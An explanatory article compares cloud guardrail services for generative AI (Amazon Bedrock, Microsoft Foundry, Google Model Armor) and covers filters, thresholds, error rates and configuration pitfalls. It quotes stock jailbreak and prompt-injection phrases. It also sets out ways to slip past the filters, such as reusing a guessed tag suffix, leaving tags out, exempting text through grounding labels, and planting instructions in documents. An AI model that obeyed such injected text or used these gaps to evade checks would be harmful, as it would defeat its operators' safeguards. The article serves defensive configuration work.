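# Cloud guardrail services for generative AI: controls, responsibilities and gaps

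## What a cloud guardrail service does

A cloud guardrail service checks what goes into a generative AI model and what comes out of it. Companies that build applications on generative AI often rent the models from a cloud platform, and the large platforms sell these checks alongside the models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft has guardrails in its Foundry platform, and Google Cloud offers Model Armor. A typical customer would be a bank that wants its online assistant to decline questions about investments, keep account numbers out of its replies and resist users who try to misuse it.

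The provider builds and runs the detectors, which are classifiers, pattern matchers and other programs that determine whether a text contains, say, hate speech or a credit card number. The customer chooses which checks to run, how strict to make them and where to apply them. The resulting named set of filters and settings is called a guardrail. A filter is one check within it, which Amazon calls a policy and Microsoft a control. Filters that grade their findings have a threshold, the severity or confidence at which a finding counts as a violation. The guardrail returns a verdict, and either the platform or the customer's application acts on it. Protection therefore depends on two parties with different knowledge, since the provider does not know what each application is for and the customer did not build the detectors.

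### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks the bank's assistant how to invest so they can draw $5,000 a month in retirement. The message first goes to the application, which the bank wrote and runs. The application usually adds other material, such as standing instructions to the model, earlier turns of the conversation or documents from a search. It then sends the platform a request that specifies which guardrail to apply.

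The provider checks the input next. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says the service evaluates the input against all configured filters in parallel to save time. If a filter finds a violation, Bedrock discards the model call and returns a message that the customer configured in advance. The retirement question is an example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), where the customer has ruled out a topic named "Fiduciary Advice". The user gets an apology instead of an answer, and the bank pays for the check but not for the model.

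When the input passes, the model generates a response on the provider's platform, though another company may have trained the model. The provider then checks the response and returns it unchanged if it finds no violation. Otherwise, Bedrock either replaces the whole response with the configured message or masks the sensitive parts and returns the rest. In AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters*, a model summarises a call about a cancelled hotel booking, and the guardrail masks the caller's name, email address and booking number. AWS supplied the detectors for names and email addresses, but the customer had to write a pattern for booking numbers that matches any run of eight hexadecimal characters. A blocked response costs the customer more than a blocked prompt because AWS charges for both checks and for the text that the user never sees.

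Finally, the bank's application displays whatever came back. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes much the same route but is clearer about who stops what. When Model Armor finds a violation in its blocking mode, it logs the event and issues a verdict. The service that called Model Armor has to enforce the verdict, and the wording the user sees depends on how the customer designed the application.

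Intervention points are the places in the flow where a check runs. A simple chat has two, input and output. Microsoft supports two more for agents, which are model-driven systems that can call tools such as search, email or a database. One check covers the tool call the agent proposes, and the other covers the tool's response.

### Three layers of protection

The model can refuse a harmful request, or the platform's default filters or the customer's own guardrail can block it. These outcomes may look alike in the chat window.

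Developers train models to decline certain requests, and these refusals happen inside the model, without a filter. Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has students ask a model for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, and warns that the model may "self-censor" while the content filter lets the exchange through. A polite refusal is therefore not evidence that a filter works. A customer who switches models also changes these trained refusals, even if the guardrail settings stay the same.

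Default filters operate outside the model. On Foundry, Microsoft assigns every model a guardrail named Microsoft.DefaultV2 unless the customer chooses another. For models that Azure sells directly, only customers with Microsoft's approval may turn off the content filters. Customers cannot configure some of the filters that Google Cloud runs on its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour.

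A customer's guardrail can block content that neither the model's developer nor the platform would think to forbid. A bank, for example, may have its own reasons to keep its assistant from discussing retirement savings, even though the subject is harmless and a general-purpose model ought to answer questions about it. When AWS introduced its service in *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023), it said that many models already had built-in protections but that customers wanted to tailor them to their own uses and policies. Tailoring can also loosen protections. Microsoft has let Azure OpenAI customers create filters less strict than the default where their use requires it.

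It is hard to tell from providers' claims how much a guardrail adds to a model's own refusals. When Bedrock Guardrails left preview, AWS announced that it could block "as much as 85% more harmful content" than the native protection of some models on Bedrock. The announcement gives no dataset, method, model names or baseline block rate. Without the baseline, the percentage means little. An 85% increase could take a system from 50 harmful items blocked in a hundred to about 92, or from 10 to about 18.

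### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Some users and outsiders attack the layers directly. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own safety rules. The examples in Microsoft's *Content filtering* include a prompt about a character with no limitations and a request to talk only in URL encoding, which turns characters into codes for web addresses.

Prompt injection is text that tries to replace the application's instructions with someone else's. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. In direct injection, the user types the new instructions. In Google Cloud's example, a user tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and reveal the system's API keys, the secret codes that give programs access to a service.

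Indirect injection arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool. The user is often innocent and may be the victim. If someone asks the bank's assistant to summarise a PDF containing an instruction to recommend a fraudulent website, a check on the user's words will find nothing wrong, so the detector has to read the document too. It also has to look for something other than offensive content, since an injected instruction can be polite and do harm only because the wrong person gave it.

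The providers group these attacks differently. Microsoft lists attacks in the user's prompt and indirect attacks as separate risks. Google Cloud has one filter for both jailbreaks and prompt injection, and can apply it to the text of PDFs and office documents. In June 2026 AWS began to offer separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the application's hidden instructions) (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). A customer who compares two products by the label "prompt attack" may therefore be comparing checks for different attacks.

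### Attached to a model call, or separate from it

A customer can use a guardrail in two ways. In the attached route, which the retirement question above followed, the application names a guardrail in its request to the model, and the platform runs both checks and enforces the result. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes a separate route, a call named ApplyGuardrail, which involves no model. The application sends text marked as input or output and gets back a field that reads "intervened" or "none", a list of what the filters found, and, after an intervention, the masked text or the configured message.

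Because the separate call involves no model, it works for a model hosted anywhere. In *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), AWS promoted it for custom and third-party models outside Bedrock. Model Armor also supports models on several clouds. Microsoft sells its detectors as a separate service, Azure AI Content Safety, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* suggests uses that need no AI model, such as screening product listings on a marketplace or chat rooms in a game. Foundry's guardrails use classifiers from the same service.

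The separate route gives the customer more control over when text is checked. An application that searches a document store before it answers can check the user's question before the search instead of waiting for the final response. But the customer also becomes responsible for enforcement. The application's code has to send the text, wait for the result, read it and stop the exchange when necessary. A mistake at any of these steps can mean that the detector has no effect, even if it works correctly.

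AWS's newest API call, InvokeGuardrailChecks, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each safety check and never blocks or masks anything, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. The customer doesn't need to set up a guardrail first, but has to decide what score counts as a violation and write the code that responds. AWS intends the call for agents, whose many steps carry different risks.

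### Counting a filter's errors

Every detector that estimates will miss some harmful items and flag some harmless ones. In this example with invented figures, the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and a filter sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

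The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the filter catches (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags (198 out of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (90 out of 288, or about 31%). Although the first two rates look good, more than two of every three flags are wrong because harmless items are so much more common.

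Precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages, so it does not carry over from one setting to another. If a tester gave the same filter 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, it would flag 90 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones, for a precision of about 98%. A buyer who sees only the 98% figure will underestimate how many complaints to expect.

A stricter threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Model Armor lets customers flag only high-confidence findings, those of medium confidence and above, or those of low confidence and above. Google Cloud rates the risk of false positives at these settings as very low, moderate and high, respectively. In the bank's case, a stricter setting might catch 97 harmful messages instead of 90 but flag 5% of the harmless ones, stopping 297 more of them than before. Whether that is worthwhile depends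 on what harm the seven additional harmful messages could do, which is why the providers leave much of the choice to the customer.

### Origins

Configurable filters came to market soon after the models did. The earliest dated announcement from the three providers came at Microsoft's Build conference in 2023, where the company introduced content filters for the Azure OpenAI service that let customers list banned or allowed words, phrases and entities (Microsoft, 2023). Azure AI Content Safety became generally available on October 17, 2023 (Han, 2023, *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety*). AWS opened the preview of Bedrock Guardrails on November 28, 2023, with denied topics and filters for hate, insults, sexual content and violence. The service became generally available in April 2024, adding filters for personal data, listed words, criminal misconduct and prompt attacks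 (AWS, 2024, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available*). It supported only English at the time.

Google Cloud's starting date is less clear. The Google Cloud release notes date the preview of generative AI on the Vertex AI platform to May 10, 2023 and its general availability to June 7, but have no entry for the first adjustable filters. An undated Google Cloud guide describes safety scores on Vertex AI for which customers could set their own thresholds. Model Armor, the separate service, first appears in the *Model Armor release notes* on February 3, 2025. Ramamoorthy (2025) declared it generally available on March 5 in *Announcing AI Protection*.

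### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of what outsiders know about these services comes from the providers' documentation. It is the best source on intended behaviour, such as which filters exist, the order in which checks run and what a customer may change. But it is poor evidence of how well the detectors work, and it can be confusing even about the design. For example, Microsoft's table of severity levels for Foundry describes the "Low" setting as flagging content of low severity and above, but labels it the least restrictive. It describes "High" as flagging only the most severe content, but labels it "most restrictive". A customer who wanted strict filtering and relied on the labels would choose the setting that, according to its description, flags the least content.

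Responsibility frameworks and laws assign duties to providers and customers. They help to settle who should have tested a filter or switched it on, but no framework can show whether anyone did.

Comparative tests measure performance on the dataset, settings and date that the tester chose. The date matters because providers update their detectors, so a score from last year may be for a detector that is no longer in use. Google Cloud introduced version 3 of its Model Armor filters on May 25, 2026 and version 4 on September 18, and it plans to retire the first two versions in most regions that December. AWS periodically and automatically updates the models behind its filters, and advises customers to keep testing.

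Observing guardrails in use, through logs, surveys or incident reports, can show which filters customers turn on and how often those filters step in, but it does not reveal the harmful messages that the filters miss. In the bank's table, someone reviewing the violation log can sort the 288 flagged messages into 90 correct flags and 198 mistakes, and so calculate the precision. Finding the 10 harmful messages that the filter missed would also require reading the 9,712 messages that passed.

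## How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails work

Amazon Bedrock runs a guardrail's filters in parallel on the input and, if the model call goes ahead, checks the response too. Only a filter the customer has set to block can cancel the call or replace the whole response. The response check skips the intermediate working that some models produce before they answer, which AWS's *Create your guardrail* calls reasoning content.

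A guardrail needs at least one filter, plus messages to show when it blocks a prompt or a response. The customer edits a working draft, tries it in a test window and then saves a version, which the application names in its requests. For most filters, the customer can choose separately for input and output whether the filter runs and what it does. One option is to only report what the filter finds, so a bank could test a new filter on real traffic before letting it block anything.

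| Filter | How the detector decides | What it checks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | A classifier's confidence in each category | Input and output | Block or report |
| Prompt attacks | A classifier's confidence | Input | Block or report |
| Denied topics | The customer's written definition | Input and output | Block or report |
| Word lists | Exact match | Input and output | Block or report |
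| Personal data | A machine-learning model that uses context | Input and output | Block, mask or report |
| Custom patterns | A match with the customer's pattern | Input and output | Block, mask or report |
| Contextual grounding | Scores against a source and a question | Output | Block or report |
| Automated Reasoning | Logical rules | Output, together with the question | Report |

### Harmful content and prompt attacks

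The harmful content filter has five categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. For each one, a classifier assigns a confidence level of none, low, medium or high that the text belongs in that category. The same sentence could rate high for hate, medium for violence and low for insults.

The customer sets a filter strength for each category. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Low strength blocks only high-confidence findings, Medium adds medium-confidence findings and High adds low-confidence ones. The strength therefore determines how confident the classifier must be for content to be blocked, regardless of how severe the content is. Low strength will block a mild insult that the classifier identifies with high confidence, but it will let through a veiled threat that the classifier rates as violence with low confidence. AWS's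 *GuardrailContentFilter* lists both the confidence and the strength in the verdict, so a customer investigating a complaint can see whether the classifier had high confidence or the setting was strict.

Prompt attacks are technically a sixth category with the same four filter strengths. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* illustrates jailbreaks with "Do Anything Now" prompts, prompt injection with an order to forget everything and become a chef, and prompt leakage with a request to repeat everything above the message. The API has settings for this filter on input only, although the console instructions on the same page mention different levels for prompts and responses.

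Attacks of this sort are hard to distinguish from legitimate instructions. A developer might begin a prompt by telling the model that it is a polite banking assistant, and an attacker might tell it that it is a chemistry expert. The two instructions have the same form, but the second is an attack because a user wrote it. The application therefore has to mark the user's text with the input tags described below so that the filter can separate it from the developer's instructions.

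### Topics, words and personal data

Customers define denied topics in ordinary language. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, each topic needs a name and a short definition, and can include up to five sample phrases. For the topic "Investment Advice", the definition covers guidance on managing or allocating money to earn a return, and one sample phrase is a question about whether to invest in gold. A guardrail can have up to 30 denied topics.

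The wording of the definition matters because the detector works from it. AWS tells customers to describe the subject rather than write an instruction such as "block everything about cryptocurrency". It also rules out exceptions and negative definitions, such as "everything except medical information". A bank can therefore list subjects that its assistant must avoid, but it can't use this filter to confine the assistant to banking.

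Names and individual words belong in the word filter. It accepts up to 10,000 entries of no more than three words each, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, and includes a profanity list that AWS keeps up to date. The filter looks for exact matches, so it is predictable, but if the bank lists a competitor's name, the filter won't catch a nickname or misspelling that the bank hasn't listed.

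The filter for personally identifiable information (PII) covers 31 types, including names, email addresses, passwords and card numbers. Its detector is probabilistic and relies on context, since the same string of digits could be a phone number, an account number or something harmless. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* advises customers to submit more surrounding text because the model does worse on single words and short phrases. The list includes national identifiers only from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, so a bank in France or India would have to write its own patterns for tax or identity numbers.

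Customers define their own patterns with regular expressions, which describe sequences of characters, such as two letters followed by six digits. AWS does not support lookaround, which makes a match depend on the neighbouring text. A pattern therefore can't use lookaround to pick out a six-digit number only when "booking" comes just before it.

When the filter masks an item, it replaces it with a label such as {NAME}. This protects the text sent to the model and the text it returns, but unmasked copies can remain elsewhere. If the customer has turned on logging of model calls, the log keeps the original request, including the personal data. The verdict also contains the original value so that the application can use it, which means a developer who stores full verdicts for debugging may also store the data that the filter masked. The filter does not examine the fields that carry tool calls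 and their results.

### Contextual grounding

Many applications look up documents and ask the model to answer from them. The contextual grounding check tests whether the model did so. It takes the reference source, the user's question and the model's response, and gives the response two scores. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures whether the response answers the question.

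AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists a bank's charges, including 23.99% for late credit card payments. If a customer asks about the card's transaction charge and the model replies 23.99%, the answer is relevant but ungrounded, because 23.99% is the late payment charge. If the customer asks about a checking account and the model gives the late payment charge, the answer is grounded but irrelevant.

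The customer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99. If both minimums are 0.7, Bedrock blocks a response that scores below 0.7 on either. A higher minimum blocks more unsupported answers but also more good ones.

The grounding check compares the response only with the source. If the bank's list of charges is out of date, a response that repeats an old fee will score well, while a correct fee from the model's training will count as ungrounded. The relevance score is also less strict than it might appear, because the service divides a long response into chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is.

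### Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks compare a response with the customer's rules, which the service first converts to formal logic. They suit subjects where several conditions interact, such as mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and employee benefits.

To create a policy, the customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook. In AWS's demonstration with airline ticket rules, the system broke the document into small units, translated each into logic, validated the translations and combined them into one model. The result consists of rules and variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses the example of a company that offers parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. The rule has three variables:

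isFullTime **and** tenureMonths > 12 **⇒** eligibleForParentalLeave

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". AWS also generates a report that scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the policy covers and how faithfully its rules represent the document. The report links every rule to the sentences it came from, so someone in human resources can review it without knowing formal logic.

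Suppose an employee says they are full-time and have been at the company for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. The model answers yes. Several language models independently translate the exchange into the policy's variables. The question gives two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the answer gives one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, then tests the claim against the rule. Since 18 is more than 12, the rule makes the employee eligible and the result is VALID.

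AWS gives a worked example of only this first case. The other cases below follow from its definitions of the results, assuming the policy contains no other rule.

| What the employee says | What the model answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | VALID: the rule proves the claim |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | INVALID: the claim contradicts the rule |
| Full-time, no length of service | Eligible | SATISFIABLE: true after 18 months, but not necessarily after 6 |
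| Part-time, 18 months | Eligible | SATISFIABLE: the rule does not cover part-time employees |

The last row could easily surprise the person who wrote the policy. In everyday English, "full-time employees can take leave after a year" suggests that part-time employees cannot, but it doesn't logically imply this, so the solver has no grounds to reject the model's answer. For the same answer to come back INVALID, the company would need a second rule that anyone eligible must be full-time and have more than 12 months of service.

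The service returns other results when it cannot settle an exchange. IMPOSSIBLE means that the premises contradict each other or the rules, as when someone claims to be both full-time and part-time. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means that too few of the translating models interpreted the text the same way. The customer sets the required level of agreement, and lowering it produces more definite results but also more mistaken translations. Several models can misread a sentence in the same way, so agreement does not guarantee a correct translation.

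AWS considers variable descriptions the most important factor in translation. If tenureMonths is described only as "how long the employee has worked", the models may not convert "2 years" into 24. A better description includes instructions to count complete months and convert years to months.

The check covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the result may be VALID. The service will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but the application has to look for it.

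According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, these checks never block anything. The application reads the findings and decides whether to show the response, ask the user for more information or send the model the rules it broke so it can try again. The checks support only US English. They do not detect prompt injection, so AWS recommends using them alongside the content filters.

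### The 99% claim

AWS has made unusually strong claims for Automated Reasoning. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS said that such tools were "not guessing or predicting accuracy" and could "definitively verify compliance" with a policy. When the feature left preview, AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" (large language models) in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In the same sentence, it promised "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

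According to the technical documentation, the solver's step is mathematically sound, so its result is right if the translation is right. Language models produce the translation, and AWS acknowledges that it may contain errors. The proof therefore covers the step from variables to result, but not the steps from the handbook to the rules or from the conversation to the variables. AWS similarly said in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

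The 99% figure is a maximum ("up to"), so a customer with a vague policy could get much less. It also refers to detecting *correct* responses, while a customer who buys the feature to stop hallucinations mainly wants to know how many incorrect ones it catches.

The difference can be large. In an invented example, a checker reviews 1,000 responses, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. If it accepts all the correct responses and catches 40 of the wrong ones, it is 99% accurate but misses a fifth of the hallucinations. AWS's claim is compatible with a better or worse result, so customers would have to test their own policy on responses they know to be right or wrong.

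### Input tags

Developers using Bedrock's InvokeModel call can tag the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should check. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests tagging only the user's latest message when the other parts are trusted or have already been through the filters. This saves time and money and prevents the filters from reacting to the developer's own instructions.

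The result depends on where the tags are.

| Tags in an InvokeModel prompt | What the guardrail checks |
|---|---|
| Around the user's message only | That message, with all input filters including prompt attacks |
| None | The prompt, but not for prompt attacks |
| Around the wrong text | The wrong text, so the user's message goes unchecked |

Missing tags are easy to overlook because the filters for hate, violence and denied topics still work, so the guardrail seems active. But without tags, the filter for jailbreaks and prompt injection does nothing, even at its highest strength. AWS's documentation is also inconsistent about whether guardrails check system prompts, the developer's standing instructions. The page on tags says a guardrail checks the complete prompt when there are no tags, while the page on contextual grounding says it doesn't check system prompts by default.

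Attackers can also exploit the tags. Each tag ends in a suffix that the developer chooses, and AWS recommends a new random one for every request. If the suffix never changes, a user who learns it can type the closing tag in the middle of a message. The rest of the message then falls outside the tags, so the guardrail doesn't check it.

Developers have to decide whether to trust search results. They may leave the results untagged because they come from the company's own document store, but if outsiders can add to that store, a document could contain an injected instruction that no input filter checks.

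Contextual grounding creates a similar but less obvious gap. Developers mark the reference source and the user's question for this check, and Bedrock then exempts both from the other filters unless the developer marks them a second time. A developer who turns on grounding to make answers more accurate could therefore switch off prompt attack detection for the user's question. For InvokeModel, AWS recommends placing the grounding tag inside an ordinary input tag, although it states on its page about input tags that nesting is not allowed. Developers should test this approach before relying on it.

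Bedrock's Converse call uses labelled blocks of content instead of tags. Labelling text for grounding exempts it from the other filters, as tagging does, but a second label brings it back under them. AWS's console, including its test window, can't check just part of a prompt, so customers can test a guardrail's filters there but have to run their application's own code to find a misplaced tag.

### Using the filters without a model call

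Most filters behave the same way in ApplyGuardrail, the separate call, as in a model call. For contextual grounding, the application has to send the source, the question and the response as separate blocks and label the first two, because ApplyGuardrail doesn't generate a model response.

Bedrock uses blocks labelled only as source or question solely for the grounding check. The other filters have nothing to examine unless at least one block has no label or is labelled as guarded content. An application that labels every block only as source or question will therefore get no findings from its content filters, whatever the text contains.

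ApplyGuardrail can also return Automated Reasoning findings. These findings never block content, so the application must check them instead of relying on the overall verdict.

### Standard and Classic tiers

AWS offers some filters in two versions, called tiers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced them, and contextual grounding now has them too. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the differences.

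| | Classic | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, French and Spanish | Up to 60 at launch |
| Definition of a denied topic | 200 characters | 1,000 characters |
| Prompt leakage | Not detected | Detected |
| Harmful content inside computer code | No specific support | Checks comments, names and quoted text |
| Contextual grounding | Penalises anything not stated in the source | Allows reasoning and conversational phrasing |
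| Processing in other AWS regions | Not supported | Required |

AWS says Standard also handles misspellings and other variations better, and the company's own tests show higher recall for harmful content. The main drawback, shown in the last row, is that customers must let AWS route guardrail requests to data centres in other regions. A bank with rules on where it may process data would need to check the permitted destinations.

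In June 2025, AWS set existing customers' guardrails to the Classic tier, rather than the better-performing one, so that the guardrails' behaviour would not change, according to *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college. The grounding check still uses Classic if the customer doesn't specify a tier. An update through the API replaces the whole configuration, so a developer who changes a threshold and leaves out the tier will accidentally reset the check to Classic.

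The same response can get a different grounding score in each tier, so AWS advises customers to retest their thresholds on their own data before switching tiers.

### Charges and automatic updates

AWS prices each type of filter separately and charges only for those a guardrail contains. Tech Jacks Solutions, a third-party site, reported in May 2026, citing AWS's price page, that word lists and custom patterns were free. AWS charges for every Automated Reasoning validation request, including those that end in an ambiguous translation. This pricing gives customers a reason to leave out unnecessary filters, and perhaps some they need.

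AWS automatically updates the detectors to add functions and respond to new attacks. A saved version of a guardrail preserves the customer's settings, such as filter strengths and topic definitions, but the behaviour of the models that apply them can still change. AWS presents the tiers as a way to control when to adopt new capabilities, but its notice about updates does not exempt the Classic tier.

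A prompt that passed in March could therefore fail in June, or the reverse, even if the customer changes nothing. Customers can follow AWS's advice to keep testing by regularly running a fixed set of prompts and responses. The set should include both harmful and harmless items, because an update that catches more attacks may also block more ordinary questions.

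## How Microsoft Foundry guardrails and Google Model Armor work

Microsoft Foundry assigns every model a guardrail by default, and the platform blocks content itself. Google Cloud customers must enable and configure Model Armor themselves, and the service that calls Model Armor does the blocking. The two also grade content differently, and on both, "High" means something different from what it means on Amazon Bedrock.

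### The parts of a Foundry control

Microsoft defines a control by the risk it detects, the intervention points where the check runs, and the action taken when the risk is detected. A bank might have one control that blocks violent content in the user's input and the model's output, and another that checks for personal data only in the output.

To create a control in the Foundry portal, a developer selects a risk, and the portal then recommends intervention points and an action. The portal leaves out points that don't apply to the risk. For example, an attack by the user can only arrive in the user's input, so the developer can't check for it anywhere else. Microsoft estimates that each intervention point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, and suggests that busy applications start with only the essential controls.

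Besides harmful content and prompt attacks, Foundry can check for personal data, answers that the source documents don't support, and protected material. Protected material means known text, such as song lyrics or recipes, and code that matches public repositories. When the filter finds matching code, it can return the address of a matching GitHub repository and its licence, so the developer can comply with the licence instead of discarding the code.

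One guardrail can apply to several models and agents, and an agent's own guardrail replaces the one on its model. A developer can also name a different guardrail in a request header, which overrides the model's guardrail for that call. If no guardrail has that name, the platform returns an error. An auditor of the bank's assistant would therefore need to check the application's code as well as the guardrail assigned to the model, because the code may select a more lenient one.

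### Severity levels

Foundry's classifiers grade each text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft uses "low" for mild material such as prejudiced opinions, "medium" for material such as bullying or graphic depictions, and "high" for extremist content or the endorsement of serious harm.

These grades measure how serious the content is, whereas Bedrock's measure how confident the classifier is. The customer sets the threshold, which is the lowest severity that counts as a violation and can differ between input and output. Microsoft publishes a sample text for each grade. The table applies the three settings to the samples for violence, assuming that the classifier grades them as Microsoft does and that the control blocks what it flags.

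| Sample text | Severity | Set to Low | Set to Medium | Set to High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, I had a blast!" | Safe | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A claim that physical punishment does not harm children | Low | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Advice to kill a stranger in another city | Medium | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| A plan to threaten a hospital with explosives | High | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

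The third row shows how much the High setting lets through. Microsoft grades advice on killing a stranger as medium severity, though many people would consider it severe. A customer who blocks only high-severity content therefore depends on the model to refuse to give such advice.

Low, the strictest setting, has problems too, because it can block people who are asking for help. Microsoft's sample of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Medium lets the message reach the model, which can respond with support, but Low blocks it, and the person sees whatever the developer wrote for blocked requests. A company that chooses Low should decide in advance what that person will see.

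For hate, the low grade includes slurs quoted in dictionaries or research papers, and even text that defends a group. For images, it includes pictures of the "No Hate Speech" movement. The strictest setting could therefore block much of the ordinary work of a university or a campaign against racism.

### Labels that contradict the settings

In June 2026, Microsoft still labelled the Low setting "least restrictive" and the High setting "most restrictive", which contradicts its descriptions of these settings. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a guide to the older Foundry portal, calls filtering at low, medium and high severity the "strictest filtering configuration", which matches the descriptions, not the newer labels.

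The likely explanation is that two scales run in opposite directions. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails* (2026), an unofficial guide for an insurance company, lists the portal's options as "High blocking", "Medium blocking" and "Lowest blocking". "High" here refers to the amount of blocking, so "High blocking" stops content of low severity and above. Microsoft's own troubleshooting advice also gives "High blocking" as an example of a setting that may be too restrictive.

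At least one customer has lost time to this confusion. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, describes a four-hour session with Azure support, whose staff recommended High because they believed it would let more severe content through. Kumar tried High, found that it blocked more, and went back to Low. This is one user's post on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, and Microsoft has not confirmed it, but it is consistent with a portal scale on which higher settings block more.

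Microsoft's configuration advice could mislead people in the same way. It tells customers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and then adjust downward. A customer who followed this literally on the severity scale would start with the most lenient filter.

A developer can check what a setting does by sending a text that the classifier grades as low and reading two fields in the result, the severity and whether the platform filtered the text. If the severity is low and the text was filtered, the strictest setting is in force. Customers who stay at Medium avoid the problem, since Medium is in the middle of both scales.

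### Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for prompt attacks, checks user prompts and documents separately. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* distinguishes the two by attacker, who is the user in user prompt attacks and a third party using indirect injection in document attacks.

The user prompt check looks for four kinds of attack:

- attempts to change the system's rules, such as telling the model to forget its instructions
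- fake conversations inside a single message, meant to make the model believe it has already agreed to something
- role-play, where the user gives the model a persona without its usual limits
- encoding, where the user asks for ciphers or other transformations that may get around the rules

Microsoft's definition of role-play also covers attributing emotions, thoughts or opinions to the system. Read literally, this could include a harmless question about how the assistant feels, so a company running a companion or storytelling app has good reason to test the filter on ordinary conversations first.

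The document check covers the same four kinds of attack and adds others defined by their purpose, including data theft, fraud, malware and making the model unusable. In Microsoft's example, a document contains an instruction to post on the company's blog that its security has been breached.

Both checks give a yes-or-no answer. Customers who get too many false positives can't lower the sensitivity as they could on Bedrock or Model Armor, but they can switch the check off or have it report without blocking. Microsoft warns that Prompt Shields may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and recommends more layers of validation.

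The document check also depends on the application's code. In a chat request, Foundry checks the latest user message for harmful content and user prompt attacks. To have a document checked, the customer must add the control to the guardrail, and the developer must put the document between special document markers and escape its contents, which means rewriting characters such as line breaks so that the safety system can parse the text. If the bank's developers turn on the control but forget the markers, the assistant may summarise an email with a hidden instruction in it without any document check, even though the guardrail lists one.

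### The default guardrail

Customers can't edit the default guardrail, Microsoft.DefaultV2. To change a setting, they create their own guardrail and assign it to the model. A model removed from that guardrail goes back to the default.

The table gives the defaults for text models, combining Microsoft's current list with the settings in *Configure content filters*.

| Filter | Default | What the customer may change |
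|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | On at Medium, for input and output | Any customer may move the threshold, but turning the filter off requires approval |
| User prompt attacks | On, for input | Any customer may turn it off |
| Document attacks | Off | Any customer may turn it on |
| Protected text and code | On, for output | Any customer may turn it off |
| Groundedness (preview) | Off | Any customer may turn it on |
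| Personal data (preview) | Off | Any customer may turn it on |

The third row matters most for applications that read outside material. If a bank keeps the default guardrail and lets its assistant read customers' emails, the guardrail checks what users type but doesn't check the emails for hidden instructions.

Microsoft requires customers to keep some protected material filters on in certain cases to stay covered by its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against some copyright claims. A developer who turns off the code filter because it interrupts a programming assistant could lose that coverage without noticing any technical problem.

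Microsoft's defaults vary by model type. For models that accept images, it adds a check for prompts that try to identify people or infer sensitive attributes. For image generators, it adds checks for depictions of public figures, deceptive images of political candidates, and characters owned by studios.

### Annotating and blocking

A Foundry control can either annotate, which means reporting what it found, or annotate and block. For the harm categories, an annotation shows the category, the severity and whether the platform filtered the content. For the yes-or-no detectors, it shows whether the detector found anything and whether the platform acted.

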